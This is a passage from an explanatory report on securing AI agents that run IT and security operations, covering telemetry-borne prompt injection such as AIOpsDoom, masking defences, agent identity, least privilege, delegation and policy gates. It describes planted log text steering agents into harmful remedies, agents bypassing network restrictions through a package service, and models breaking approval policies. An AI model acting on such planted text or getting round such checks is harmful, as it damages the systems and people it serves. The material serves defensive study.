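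Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten standard prompt injections, three times each, on the combination that was easiest for AIOpsDoom to attack, and none succeeded. In just over half the runs, the agent recognised the text as malicious. An organisation that tested its agent only with well-known injections could have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

Two commercial detectors, Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2, missed every AIOpsDoom text, and DataSentinel, a research detector, missed 85%. None of the three flagged any clean text. One likely reason for the misses is that the detectors look for attempts to override instructions, while a false diagnosis resembles the information the agent is supposed to find.

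The attacker did not need to control much of the telemetry. On the online shop, AIOpsDoom produced about 5.5 contaminated records for every 100 requests and succeeded in 92% of trials. An attacker may therefore need only one field that the inventory missed. In a smaller test, agents that inspected the system on a schedule, rather than in response to an alert, chose the attacker's remedy in 11 of 15 runs.

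These figures do not show how often an attack would succeed against a company's live systems, because the applications were test deployments and the main trials assumed a defender who was unaware of this kind of attack. Bilal and colleagues warn that another study, which ran 3,250 attack scenarios against general-purpose agents, does not provide a production-safety estimate for network or IT operations. The same caution applies to AIOpsDoom, although its setting is much closer to real operations. Of the 28 studies in Bilal and colleagues' review that directly evaluated language models for operational work, only one had security as its main contribution. A production estimate would also need to account for how many organisations let agents act on such telemetry, which checks could block an attack, and how often attackers try.

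### Masking what outsiders wrote

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' text from telemetry before the agent reads it. During setup, the defender sends a unique, harmless marker through the application's public entry points and then searches the logs, metrics and traces for it. Outsiders can write to any field where the marker appears. The search produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel service and 132 for the shop. An organisation could use the same method to check an inventory of inputs, since it can reveal fields that nobody thought to list.

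Each template identifies the part of a log entry or other record that outsiders can control. When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield replaces that part with a neutral label such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused 40 errors. The original log stays intact for human investigators.

When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. To check whether masking made the agent worse at its job, they also ran 12 benchmark tasks without an attack, three times each with and without the shield. The agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the shield and 18 of 36 without it. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the agent failed every run of five tasks under both conditions, so only the other seven could have shown any loss.

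AIOpsShield protects only the fields that its setup finds. An unusual log format may defeat its templates, and the researchers recommend that people check the templates. The shield does not stop an attacker who poisons another input or installs a malicious tool. The researchers reran their existing attacks against it but did not design new ones to defeat it. Pasquini and colleagues published the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, and later papers, including Shah and Kathrotia's, cite its findings on attacks. No one else appears to have tested the shield since.

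Pasquini and colleagues expect their attacks to work against AI-run security operations centres too, but their defence, masking, may not work as well there. Masking works in IT operations because the agent rarely needs an outsider's exact words to diagnose a fault, whereas a security analyst often needs them. If someone tries to attack a database through a web address, the suspicious part of that address is evidence of the intrusion. Replacing it with "Address#16" removes that evidence along with any text meant to manipulate the agent.

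### Following one log entry

Suppose an agent that looks after a public website can install software and edit firewall rules. Failed logins rise sharply, and the agent reads the log to find out why. Each entry contains an error code, the visitor's network address and the username the visitor tried.

| Log field | Possible writers | Model's output | Resulting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error code | The login service, from a fixed list | A correct finding that the usernames do not exist | None |
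| Network address | The server records it, but a visitor can influence which address appears | A list of addresses responsible for the failures | The agent blocks those addresses |
| Attempted username | Anyone who can reach the login page | A false diagnosis that blames the database version | The agent installs an older version with a known flaw |

The case is invented, but the last row follows the pattern that AIOpsDoom exploited. Agents also accepted downgrading software more often than any other harmful remedy, in 93% of trials. The organisation can mask the username, because the agent does not need the exact value to investigate the failures. It can also deny the agent permission to install old versions, which would help even if the organisation had left another free-text field out of the inventory.

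### Where input validation stops working

Developers already protect programs from bad input by validating it, which means checking that a value has the expected type, length and range. This works well for structured fields. A network port must be a whole number between 0 and 65535, and an error code must appear on a known list. Software can reject anything else before it reaches the model, so these fields leave no room for a sentence that could manipulate the model.

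Validation checks a value's form and cannot establish that it is true. A network address may be valid without identifying the person responsible, and a plausible number may still be false, as with false measurements in a power grid. Bilal and colleagues propose comparing different kinds of telemetry to catch some of these cases:

Consistent = 1 if d(φₘ, φₜ, φₗ) ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise

Here φₘ, φₜ and φₗ are the relevant features of the metrics, traces and logs. The function d measures how much they disagree, and δ is the largest disagreement the defender accepts, which the defender sets in advance using clean data. A result of 0 should lead to more checks or less autonomy. The data can still be wrong when the result is 1, because several sources can be wrong in the same way. The comparison may also miss a false explanation of a real fault. AIOpsDoom caused real errors, so the metrics and logs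 could both show a fault while the planted text misrepresented its cause.

Free text is harder to secure because an attacker's sentence can follow every formatting rule. Older log injection attacks insert special characters to forge or cut short an entry, and strict formatting can prevent this. The entries in the AIOpsDoom tests did not need to break the log format. The agent could treat them as true even if software stored and displayed them correctly.

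Tighter limits on an input help where the business can accept them. A site might restrict usernames to 20 letters and digits, which leaves an attacker little room to write a false diagnosis. The same limit would make support tickets, emails and incident reports useless. Partly garbling an attacker's text does not reliably stop the attack. On the hotel service, attackers could reach the agent only through web addresses in traces, where standard encoding distorted their text, and they still succeeded in 82% of trials.

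Filtering is difficult because ordinary language, unlike SQL, has no fixed characters that mark where data ends and a command begins. A sentence about a faulty software version could be an engineer's correct diagnosis or an attacker's invention, and the wording may not show which. The agent would need to know who wrote it and whether other evidence supports it.

When the agent must use free text, the organisation can reduce how much of it reaches the tools. A separate model with no tools could read each support ticket and pass the administering agent only a category and the name of an affected service, both from fixed lists. The agent would never see the ticket. The 33% success rate against Pandey and Bhujang's fixed answer forms suggests that a stranger could still cause the wrong choice, but they could no longer pass a new remedy to the agent through that ticket. The organisation can limit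 the agent's output in the same way by restricting it to a set of commands.

Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the specific fields it relied on whenever it judges an event benign. They would let it recommend inaction only if software can check the evidence.

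## Setting the agent's identity and permissions

Filters cannot reliably keep an attacker's text away from an agent that has to read free text, so the damage from an attack depends largely on the agent's permissions. Whoever sets up the agent has to decide whether it gets its own identity, whose authority it acts under, which resources and operations it may use, how long its credentials last, and what it may pass on to other agents.

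### A separate identity for each agent

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and calls it "the unit of accountability". An agent that logs in with an administrator's account is the same principal as the administrator. Other systems therefore cannot give the agent different permissions from the administrator, and their logs cannot show which of them took an action.

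*Back to the Future*, by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on public comments and conversations with companies to describe how people set agents up. Individuals commonly hand over their own personal or work credentials. Some run the agent on their own computer under their local account, which gives it access to everything they can reach. Others give it a long-lived key because that is often the fastest way to get a prototype running. Fisher and Galluzzo give no counts, so it is unclear how common each shortcut is.

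The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want every agent to be a distinct principal with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. The organisation keeps a registry of agents and their authorised roles, refuses access to any agent or key missing from it, and periodically compares it with the agents that are running. It can then cut off one agent without locking out an employee or stopping the other agents. Separate identities don't prevent manipulation, because a manipulated agent still presents its own genuine credentials.

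### Whose authority the agent acts under

An agent can act with rights delegated by the person who made the request or with rights issued to its own identity. Using its own rights creates the confused deputy problem whenever the agent has more rights than the people who can give it work. Delegation avoids this if the agent receives only rights that the requester already has. Some administrative jobs have no requester, such as those started by a monitoring alert, so someone must decide in advance what the agent may do in them.

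Delegated authority can also be far too broad. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service that hosts software projects. If the user signs in with an older type of access token, the assistant gets about 40 tools that work on every repository the user can access, and 16 of them can make changes. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes only two tools, both read-only. In a reported attack, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private repositories. A token that could only read that public repository would have prevented this, but it would also have stopped the assistant from fixing a failed build for the same user ten minutes later.

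A delegated credential should name both the person and the agent. Otherwise the receiving system may treat the agent's request as the person's own, and an investigator may later blame the wrong one.

### Least privilege when the next task is unknown

Saltzer and Schroeder formalised the principle of least privilege in 1975, but organisations rarely achieve it even without AI. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which identities across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess privileges in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. An agent that takes over an existing account also gets its unused permissions.

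*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why the principle is harder to apply to agents. A phone app usually has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and a reviewer can check that list against the code. A general agent has no fixed program to examine, because the model works out a new sequence of actions for each task. The only statement of what the agent should do may be a sentence from a user who knows little about security.

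In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, another service for managing software projects. The agent only needs permission to open that issue and write in its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the issue, so the permissions should change. But the agent's context now contains text from the issue, which an outsider may have written, and that text could influence any model that helps choose the new permissions. Clearing the context before choosing them is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned.

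Permissions are easier to set for an agent with a narrow job. An engineer can list everything an agent needs to renew website certificates, whereas an agent that investigates slow services may need to look at almost anything and change much of it. Several narrow agents are therefore easier to secure than one general administrator, although someone has to maintain a list of permissions for each.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested a way to choose an agent's permissions automatically for each task, using 600 invented office tasks at a fictional company with six departments and 15 permissions. One layer limited each department to a fixed set of permissions. A small language model then read the task description and predicted which permissions the task needed. Compared with granting everything, the department limits alone removed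 27.9% of the permissions, weighted by risk, and adding the model raised this to 84.4%.

In 21% of the 100 test tasks, the small model withheld at least one permission that the task required, more than twice the 10% limit Noyan had set beforehand for practical use. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in 11% of tasks but granted unnecessary permissions in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model. Noyan also warns that the small model will grant too many permissions if an attacker has tampered with the task description. If that description comes from a support ticket, whoever wrote the ticket can influence the agent's permissions before the agent starts.

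*PRISM* (2026) describes a different method, which removes tools and tests whether the agent can still finish the task. The method reduced the reach of a hijacked agent to 15.9% of what full access would allow, and the agent completed 78.2% of its tasks. An organisation would still need a quick way to grant missing permissions, since a refusal during an outage could prolong the outage.

Developers can also train a model to use less authority. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, even though a less privileged one would have sufficed. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model to avoid this and cut the rate of excess authority use by about seven percentage points in a 400-task study. They recommend using such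 training alongside permission gates and isolation. It cannot replace them, because an attacker who can manipulate the model may also be able to make it use excess authority.

### The patching agent

The Australian Signals Directorate's update agent, which deleted firewall logs for an employee without IT privileges, had permission to write almost anywhere in the file system. Suppose the organisation instead limits the agent, for each job, to

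Permitted = R ∩ T

where R is the set of operations the requester is entitled to have done, T is the set the task needs, and the symbol ∩ means the overlap between them.

| Operation | In R: may this employee request it? | In T: does patching need it? | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install an approved patch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the employee's own documents | Yes | No | No |
| Delete firewall logs | No | No | No |

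The agent installs the patch, but its attempt to delete the logs fails. This works only if R covers what the employee may ask the agent to do, which can be more than they could do by hand. An employee without IT privileges presumably cannot install patches across the company, so limiting the agent to their personal account rights would block the patch too. The organisation might let any employee request an approved patch but reserve anything that touches the logs for the security team.

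If software derived T from the employee's sentence, the deletion would count as part of the task, as it did under Ji and colleagues' formula. Deriving T from a fixed definition of a patching job avoids this. Even if T included the deletion, R would block it in this case, provided that software outside the model computes the overlap and issues credentials limited to it.

Now suppose a real administrator asks the agent to find out why last night's patches failed and to fix the problem. The administrator is entitled to delete logs, so R no longer blocks that action. Patches often fail because a disk is full, so T has to include deleting old files, logs among them. During its investigation the agent reads text planted by an outsider, wrongly concludes that the firewall logs are the cause, and deletes them. The rule permits the deletion because it is in both R and T.

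If the administrator had asked only for a routine patch, T would still have protected the logs. When the requester is trusted, the protection depends entirely on how narrow T is, and T is usually broadest for the diagnostic jobs in which an agent reads the most text from outsiders. One of the harmful remedies in Pasquini and colleagues' experiments was rolling back to an older software version, which is often the correct repair.

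Christodorescu and colleagues describe access control as a binary decision to allow or deny access. In their example, a coding agent legitimately needs a secret key to upload software to one server, but permission to read the key does not restrict where the agent sends it. Restricting that would require tracking the key through the model. Nobody can yet tell which inputs affected a given output, so the software would have to treat every output as if it contained the key. Checking the details of each proposed action outside the model is more practical.

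### Separate roles and fixed limits

The organisation can also have one agent read outsiders' text and another make changes. The five countries' agencies recommend defined roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. In the patching case, a reader could examine the error logs without permission to change anything, and an actuator could delete files without seeing the logs' contents. As with support tickets, the reader should pass on only choices from a fixed list, because a free-text summary may repeat a planted explanation.

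Parkinson and colleagues propose enforcing a similar separation through the service that issues credentials. They adopt an existing rule that no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The service charges the agent for extra permissions from a limited budget, and the price rises with a multiplier:

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

Here φ is the fraction of the three properties that the session would then have. The multiplier is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two, and the service refuses any permission that would add the third. A session keeps a property even after the agent gives up the permission that introduced it, because the text the agent has read stays in its context. The agent's planner can see the resulting values and choose a route with lower ones, but the limits apply whether or not it does.

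The proposal is untested, and this rule suits data theft better than sabotage. An agent that reads hostile text and then disables a firewall may never touch sensitive data. It would then have only two of the three properties, so the rule would allow the change at a higher price. The design also allows bans on single operations, so an organisation could add a stricter rule for administrative changes.

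An agent should be barred from some actions no matter who requests them. The Australian Signals Directorate advises placing agents where they cannot write to logs, which would have protected the firewall logs from both the employee and the planted text. Another process could delete old logs on a fixed schedule.

The directorate and its partners also tell organisations to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate the risk with a vulnerability in Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent. Amp could edit its own settings file, so a prompt injection could make it change those settings and run unauthorised code on the developer's computer. They recommend preventing the agent from changing such files and requiring human approval for any edit.

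This ban is harder to apply to an agent that manages accounts. Even if it cannot edit its own account, it might add rights to a group it belongs to, create a more powerful account or reset the password of someone who controls its permissions. The ban has to cover all of these routes. NIST's Fisher and Galluzzo add that an agent with strictly limited authorisation may still find and use forgotten credentials, so limiting its permissions also requires cleaning up old accounts and exposed keys.

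### How long credentials last

Many long-lived keys work for anyone who has a copy. Fisher and Galluzzo report that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs, the same places an operations agent reads. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends replacing them with credentials that expire when the job is complete. For high-impact actions, it recommends just-in-time credentials, which a system issues only when the agent needs them. Demonstrating Proof of Possession, an extension to the OAuth standard for delegated access, also ties a token to a cryptographic key held by the legitimate user, so a stolen token can't be used without that key.

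Expiry limits how long an attacker can use a stolen credential and removes access that the agent would otherwise keep between jobs. An agent that needs to edit the firewall for ten minutes a day would hold that permission about 0.7% of the time instead of all the time. The risk of manipulation probably falls by much less, because the agent reads most of its untrusted text while it is working and has the permission. Expiry helps even less if the issuing service automatically renews a credential whenever the agent requests it.

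The permission behind a credential can also become outdated before the credential expires. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a customer support agent relies on authorisation decisions stored at start-up. An attacker who has compromised one of the agent's components uses those decisions to reach account-management functions. The directorate therefore wants systems to verify identity and authorisation again for each request.

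### Passing permissions to sub-agents

An agent may divide a large job among other agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of access-control designs, describes how information gets lost when this happens. The first agent summarises the user's request and gives part of it to a second agent, which calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software it runs on but not the user. The tool then cannot check the user's rights, and the overlap used for the patching agent cannot be calculated.

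The second agent may also inherit more permissions than it needs. An agent asked only to summarise a document doesn't need its parent's permission to edit it. The usual remedy is attenuation, which lets each agent pass on only a subset of its own permissions.

Existing standards do part of this. OAuth's Token Exchange can record a chain of who is acting for whom, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that this does not narrow the permissions at each step. Macaroons and Biscuit, two established kinds of token, come closer. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) explains that anyone holding one can add restrictions to it, but nobody can use it to gain wider permissions.

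*AGENTCAP* (2026) applies the idea to agents. Each agent that delegates signs a new token for the next one, and the system rejects any request for wider authority as malformed. Before accepting a token, the system traces the chain from the last agent back to the original grant, checking at each step that the signature is valid, that the permissions stay within the previous agent's limits, and that nobody has revoked them. Rules also specify which types of agent may delegate to which and how long the chain can get.

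Suppose a patching agent is allowed to install software and restart services on 200 servers. It could give a sub-agent permission to install one patch on 20 of them for an hour. If someone then manipulated the sub-agent, it could not open a firewall port or access the other 180 servers. But if someone had manipulated the patching agent first, it could delegate a harmful installation that its own permissions allowed, and every signature would be valid. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends that agents never treat another agent's output as proof of authorisation.

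According to the same framework, sub-agents can keep running after someone shuts down the agent that started them. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes a design in which a sub-agent's credential cannot outlast its parent's, and revoking the parent's credential revokes those of all its descendants. The Australian Signals Directorate wants every delegation that an organisation has not approved in advance to have an expiry time and a record of who granted what. Without that record, an administrator who needs to stop an agent may not know which others to stop with it.

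These proposals agree on many points, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls the agreement a shared intuition among a few early sources. A buyer should not expect every product to support what the proposals agree on.

### Standards for agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence is considering how existing standards could fill these gaps. In the centre's February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", how to handle delegation, and how to connect an agent's actions to a person's authorisation. One of its three proposed use cases is an agent that analyses security information and recommends or takes action, which would cover many of the agents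 in security operations centres.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST had separately asked for advice on securing agents in general. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that agent identity, narrowly scoped credentials and least privilege were among the most frequent requests in those submissions.

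The NCCoE project has not yet produced its planned practice guide. Its page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for Super Intelligence, the US administration's term for AI), offers a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and invites further feedback on a rolling basis. A separate draft, Transaction Tokens for Agents, would carry the identities of both the user and the agent through a chain of calls. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that this draft is still an individual proposal.

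Organisations can do much of this with existing standards. Fisher and Galluzzo say that OAuth and SPIFFE, a framework that gives running software a cryptographic identity, are a starting point for identifying and authorising agents. They add that short-lived, tightly scoped credentials are available today. Administrators still have no standard for deciding which permissions an agent will need to diagnose a fault that nobody has seen before.

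## Checking each action outside the model

An agent that diagnoses faults needs broad permissions, so its account will allow some actions that are wrong for the job at hand. The operator can add a rule to the agent's instructions, such as a ban on isolating servers without approval, but that rule is just more text in the model's context, and the model may not follow it. A policy gate checks each action outside the model, so an action it rejects is not carried out, whatever the model's context contains.

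A model can break written rules even when nobody is attacking it. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial models by having them draft response plans for 200 real incidents from a SOC in the financial sector. The SOC's policy required approval before certain actions. When the prompt left the policy out, 36% of the plans from Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke it, as did 54% of those from GPT-5.2. When the prompt included it, Claude's rate rose to 87% and GPT-5.2's fell to 47%. Testing the wording on one model would therefore have told an operator little about its effect on the other. The study did not establish why the effects differed.

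### Complete mediation

A gate protects a system only if the agent cannot go around it and the gate checks every action, every time. Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation. The gate must also resist tampering, and its code should be small enough for people to verify.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that a gate of this kind keeps an agent's actions within the rules. The proof doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so it holds even if the model is jailbroken. But the gate must intercept every action and correctly identify what each one does, so the guarantee fails if the agent can act through even one unchecked route.

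Indirect routes around network restrictions are easy to miss. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations, running with some safeguards disabled, compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Network restrictions blocked the agents' direct connections, but a shared service for downloading software packages could still make outside requests on their behalf.

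Administrative systems often offer several routes to the same change. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a dialog box that checks requests before granting access to a software repository, and a command-line tool that grants the same access without a check. Zhu and Wang recommend listing every route to every protected effect, and they built a test version with 60 routes through five interfaces. They also tie each authorisation to one route, because a second route may have different default settings. Their guarantees cover only the listed routes.

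In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), every interface that can change the infrastructure accepts only the credentials of the broker, which is the gate. An agent that finds a forgotten route or key still has no credential that the target system will accept.

A second language model could act as the gate, but it would share some of the first one's weaknesses. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a gate refuses unauthorised requests 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the other 1%. The next three designs therefore use ordinary code for enforcement, because it always gives the same answer for the same inputs.

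### Tracking where data came from

Ji and colleagues built a gate called SEAgent that uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy sets rules that the programs it governs cannot override. Before deployment, someone labels every tool by what it acts on (something local, external or physical), whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its results are trustworthy or private. Ji and colleagues had a language model propose these labels and corrected them by hand. Agents and reference databases also get labels.

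During a job, SEAgent maintains a graph of how information has moved. In Ji and colleagues' door-lock attack, for example, the graph connects the search agent, the lock's agent and the lock. Just before any tool runs, SEAgent compares the graph with its rules. Its main rule against indirect prompt injection looks for an earlier tool A connected to the proposed tool B, and refuses the call if

A is external and unfiltered, and B writes or executes with moderate or high sensitivity

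The rule depends only on the text's origin and the agent's next proposed action, so the gate does not have to recognise malicious text. SEAgent clears the agent's context and the graph after each round to stop old text from losing its origin. A separate model then selects which earlier entries to restore, with their recorded origins, but it cannot rewrite them.

SEAgent's protection depends on correct labels, complete rules, trustworthy tools and the software that maintains the graph. It allows any action that no rule matches, including harmful actions the rules fail to cover. Refusing by default would be safer for administrative access, but someone would then have to write a rule for every legitimate job.

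Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, and on a second benchmark, which they extended with poisoned reference documents. Attacks on an unprotected agent succeeded 39% of the time on AgentDojo and up to 80% of the time on the second benchmark. No attack succeeded against SEAgent on either benchmark.

Ji and colleagues used a different benchmark, API-Bank, to measure how much SEAgent interfered with the agent's work. With SEAgent's memory component switched on, average correctness fell from 73.0% to 68.3%, and correctness on tasks that needed two tools fell from 74% to 50%. Without that component, the gate wrongly refused two tasks. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled as unfiltered, before trying to record health data or register an appointment. They suggest labelling Wikipedia as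 trusted, which would prevent these refusals but would also make the gate treat anything an editor had written there as trusted.

An AI administrator makes this choice harder. Suppose an agent reads logs containing strangers' text and then needs to restart a service. If the log tool is marked external and unfiltered, the rule blocks the restart and almost any other repair that starts with reading a log. If the tool is marked local, the rule does not apply, and a false diagnosis planted in the logs can lead the agent to make a harmful repair. Masking outsiders' text first, as Pasquini and colleagues did, might justify trusting the log tool, but the SEAgent tests did not include masking.

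The tests had other gaps. Ji and colleagues demonstrated the defence against confused deputies in a single case. They ran their multi-agent benchmark without labels or policy enforcement, so it measured the system's speed and task success but not its security. They ran no experiments with malicious users, and they took their attacks from existing benchmarks rather than having someone try to exploit SEAgent's labels.

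### Choosing from a closed list

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a SOC system in which the model never writes a command. Small programs on each computer report events to a central manager, which groups related events into an incident and sends it to the model. The model answers with an intent from a fixed list: block an address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script that the manager supplies as a template. It also provides a detail, such as the address to block.

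The manager then builds the command from a template written in advance for that computer's operating system. It sends the command only if

1. the intent is on the list,
2. the detail has the expected format, such as that of a network address, and
3. the finished command uses a permitted program and contains no characters that could add further commands.

This resembles the parameterised queries used to prevent SQL injection. An attacker who manipulates the model can influence which intent and target it chooses, but cannot make it write a new command. The organisation has to trust the manager, its templates and the operator's workstation, but not the model's output.

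The paper's most prominent result, an increase in detected attacks from 25.0% to 94.5%, comes from a separate filter that screens text before it reaches the model, not from the gate. The filter also increased the median response time from 0.3 to 14 seconds, which Koutidis and colleagues consider acceptable for incident response but too slow for uses such as checking logins.

The test of the gate used 54 alerts generated from three simulated intrusions, and the model proposed 41 actions in response. Thirty-six were correct proposals to block the attacker's address. One was a proposal to kill a process, but it named the wrong target, in a format that the manager would reject. The other four were proposals to block an address when the model should have proposed disabling a stolen account. All 41 actions required manual approval and the system dispatched none of them, so the test doesn't measure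 what share of attacks the system would stop in operation.

Koutidis and colleagues count the last four errors as contained because blocking an address is on the list of permitted actions. But the gate didn't correct these errors, and the intruder's stolen account would have remained active.

The evaluation did not measure how much useful work the gate prevents. The list has no intents for installing patches or rolling back a configuration, which are ordinary jobs for an operations agent, and adding them would give a manipulated model more to choose from. The evaluation also included no attacks spread over several log lines and no real industrial equipment. The paper suggests that the design would suit operational technology, but bases this on the design's architecture.

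### Checking a plan against written policy

Barbieri and colleagues check the plan earlier, before an analyst reviews it. The model builds the plan from five actions: collect forensic evidence, isolate a computer, reset administrator credentials, block an outgoing address, or restore a computer. Software called a verifier then checks the plan against four rules. One requires containment when there are clear signs of a particular kind of intrusion. Another requires collecting evidence before restoring a computer, because restoration can destroy evidence. The other two require approval to isolate or restore a computer.

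The verifier repairs plans as well as checking them. If a plan contains only "restore host", the verifier first inserts "collect forensics". It then removes "restore host" if there is no evidence of approval, leaving only "collect forensics". It records the rule behind each change. The result depends on the action list, the rules, the approval evidence and the verifier's code, but not on whether the model understood the policy.

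The released data contained no approval logs, so the verifier had to infer approval from the analysts' recorded tasks. Across 800 plans, it removed 466 unapproved actions (431 restorations and 35 isolations). No plan lost any of the steps it shared with the analysts' records for the same incident. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the models had proposed exactly 431 restorations and 35 isolations that were not in those records, and removing them could not reduce the overlap.

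The study included no attacker and executed no tools, so it did not measure how many attacks the verifier would stop. Only the two approval rules applied in the 200 incidents, although the researchers tested the other kinds of rule in a separate check. The verifier had no rules for resetting administrator credentials or blocking an outgoing address, so it would have allowed either action if a manipulated model had proposed it.

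### How much work a gate refuses

A gate can stop nearly every attack by refusing any action it cannot verify, but it will also stop much of the agent's work. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tests a gate that releases an action if the values that determine what it does, such as a destination or a command, come from a trusted source and the action sends no sensitive data to the wrong place. With no attack under way, the agent completed 42.7% of AgentDojo tasks when the gate refused all other actions, compared with 82.7% without a gate.

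In its normal mode, KAIROS holds a doubtful action instead of refusing it. The agent continues with a temporary copy of its files or a stand-in reply to a network request, so the gate can observe what the action leads to. A second language model then releases or discards the action before it becomes irreversible. In this mode, the agent completed 85.1% of tasks, and 2.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 47.0% without a gate.

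The second model may also be deceived, but it can release only actions that the fixed rules neither allow nor forbid. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) defends mixed designs on similar grounds, since the surrounding software can replace an attacker's raw text with narrow questions and limited choices.

When an automated attacker rewrote its text after each failure, 8.8% of attacks still succeeded against KAIROS. Those attacks targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. An administrator who tells an agent to carry out the steps in a support ticket creates the same weakness.

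Holding actions also works less well when the next step depends on the result. For example, an agent that restarts a service has to check whether the restart worked before continuing. On a set of open-ended tasks, the agent with KAIROS completed 37.1% while under attack, compared with 55.5% for an agent with no gate.

Those tasks came from *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan as it learns more. A gate can therefore score well on AgentDojo by keeping the agent to its first plan. The paper's own 60 tasks all require replanning, which makes them more like diagnosing a fault.

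Progent is a gate that uses a language model to derive its rules from each task, and it preserves most useful work on AgentDojo. But *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that two models with Progent completed fewer than 7% of the open-ended tasks even when they were not under attack, compared with 46.7% and 36.7% without a defence. Buyers of a gate for an AI administrator should ask for results on jobs where the agent cannot know all the steps in advance.

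### Agents that click and type

The gates described so far mostly check named operations. Computer-use agents work through a screen, mouse and keyboard, so they may have no well-defined tool calls to check. Christodorescu and colleagues consider it nonsensical to write security policies about clicks and keystrokes, because the same click could open a preview or confirm a payment. They point to a browser gate called ceLLMate, which checks the web requests that result from the clicks, since a request usually identifies the operation.

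*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a system called COBRA. Before the agent reads any outside content, a planning model writes a program with branches for the situations the agent might encounter, and lists the sites, operations and values permitted in each branch. Software then uses the current branch's list to check every web request and every call made through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

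Zingrillo and colleagues tested attacks that manipulate what the agent observes so that it takes a harmful branch of its own approved plan. The attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent and 87.8% against an earlier defence that also fixed a branching plan in advance. None succeeded against COBRA, which preserved 97% of useful work when there was no attack.

COBRA can check individual operations only if it has an approved description of what the website can do. Without one, it can restrict which sites the agent contacts but not what the agent does there. An organisation could write such a description for its own administration console. COBRA does not cover changes made through a desktop program that sends no web requests.

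Checking a full command line causes similar trouble. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted two existing gates to check shell commands and found no measurable security improvement from either. One of them, Progent, also reduced completed work by 64–75% on three of the four models for which the paper measured it. These results apply only to the adapted versions of the gates. KAIROS avoids the problem of unchecked scripts by running the agent in a virtual machine and checking file and network operations at the machine's boundary, whatever caused them. But the gate then has only a file path or an address and the data involved, with little indication of the operation's purpose.

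The objection is therefore strongest for agents with unrestricted use of a desktop or command line. If a short list of operations is enough for the job, an organisation can often avoid the problem by limiting the agent to that list.

### Isolating the wrong server

Suppose a SOC agent can isolate computers from the network by choosing "isolate host" from a closed list of actions. An outsider plants text in a web server's log, falsely identifying the company's payments database as the source of suspicious traffic. The agent accepts this and proposes isolating the database server. The action is on the list and the server's name has the right format, so the gate sends the command. Customers can no longer pay, although the attacker ran no commands.

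The example is invented, but Koutidis and colleagues list acting against a healthy machine as one of an attacker's goals. Their format check would catch a malformed name but not a valid name for the wrong server.

Limiting the agent's targets would help. The company can list the machines that the agent may isolate and leave out the payments database. The gate can also require the target to match the machine named in a field that the sensor sets. Here, the alert came from the web server, so the gate would refuse to isolate the database even if someone had listed it by mistake.

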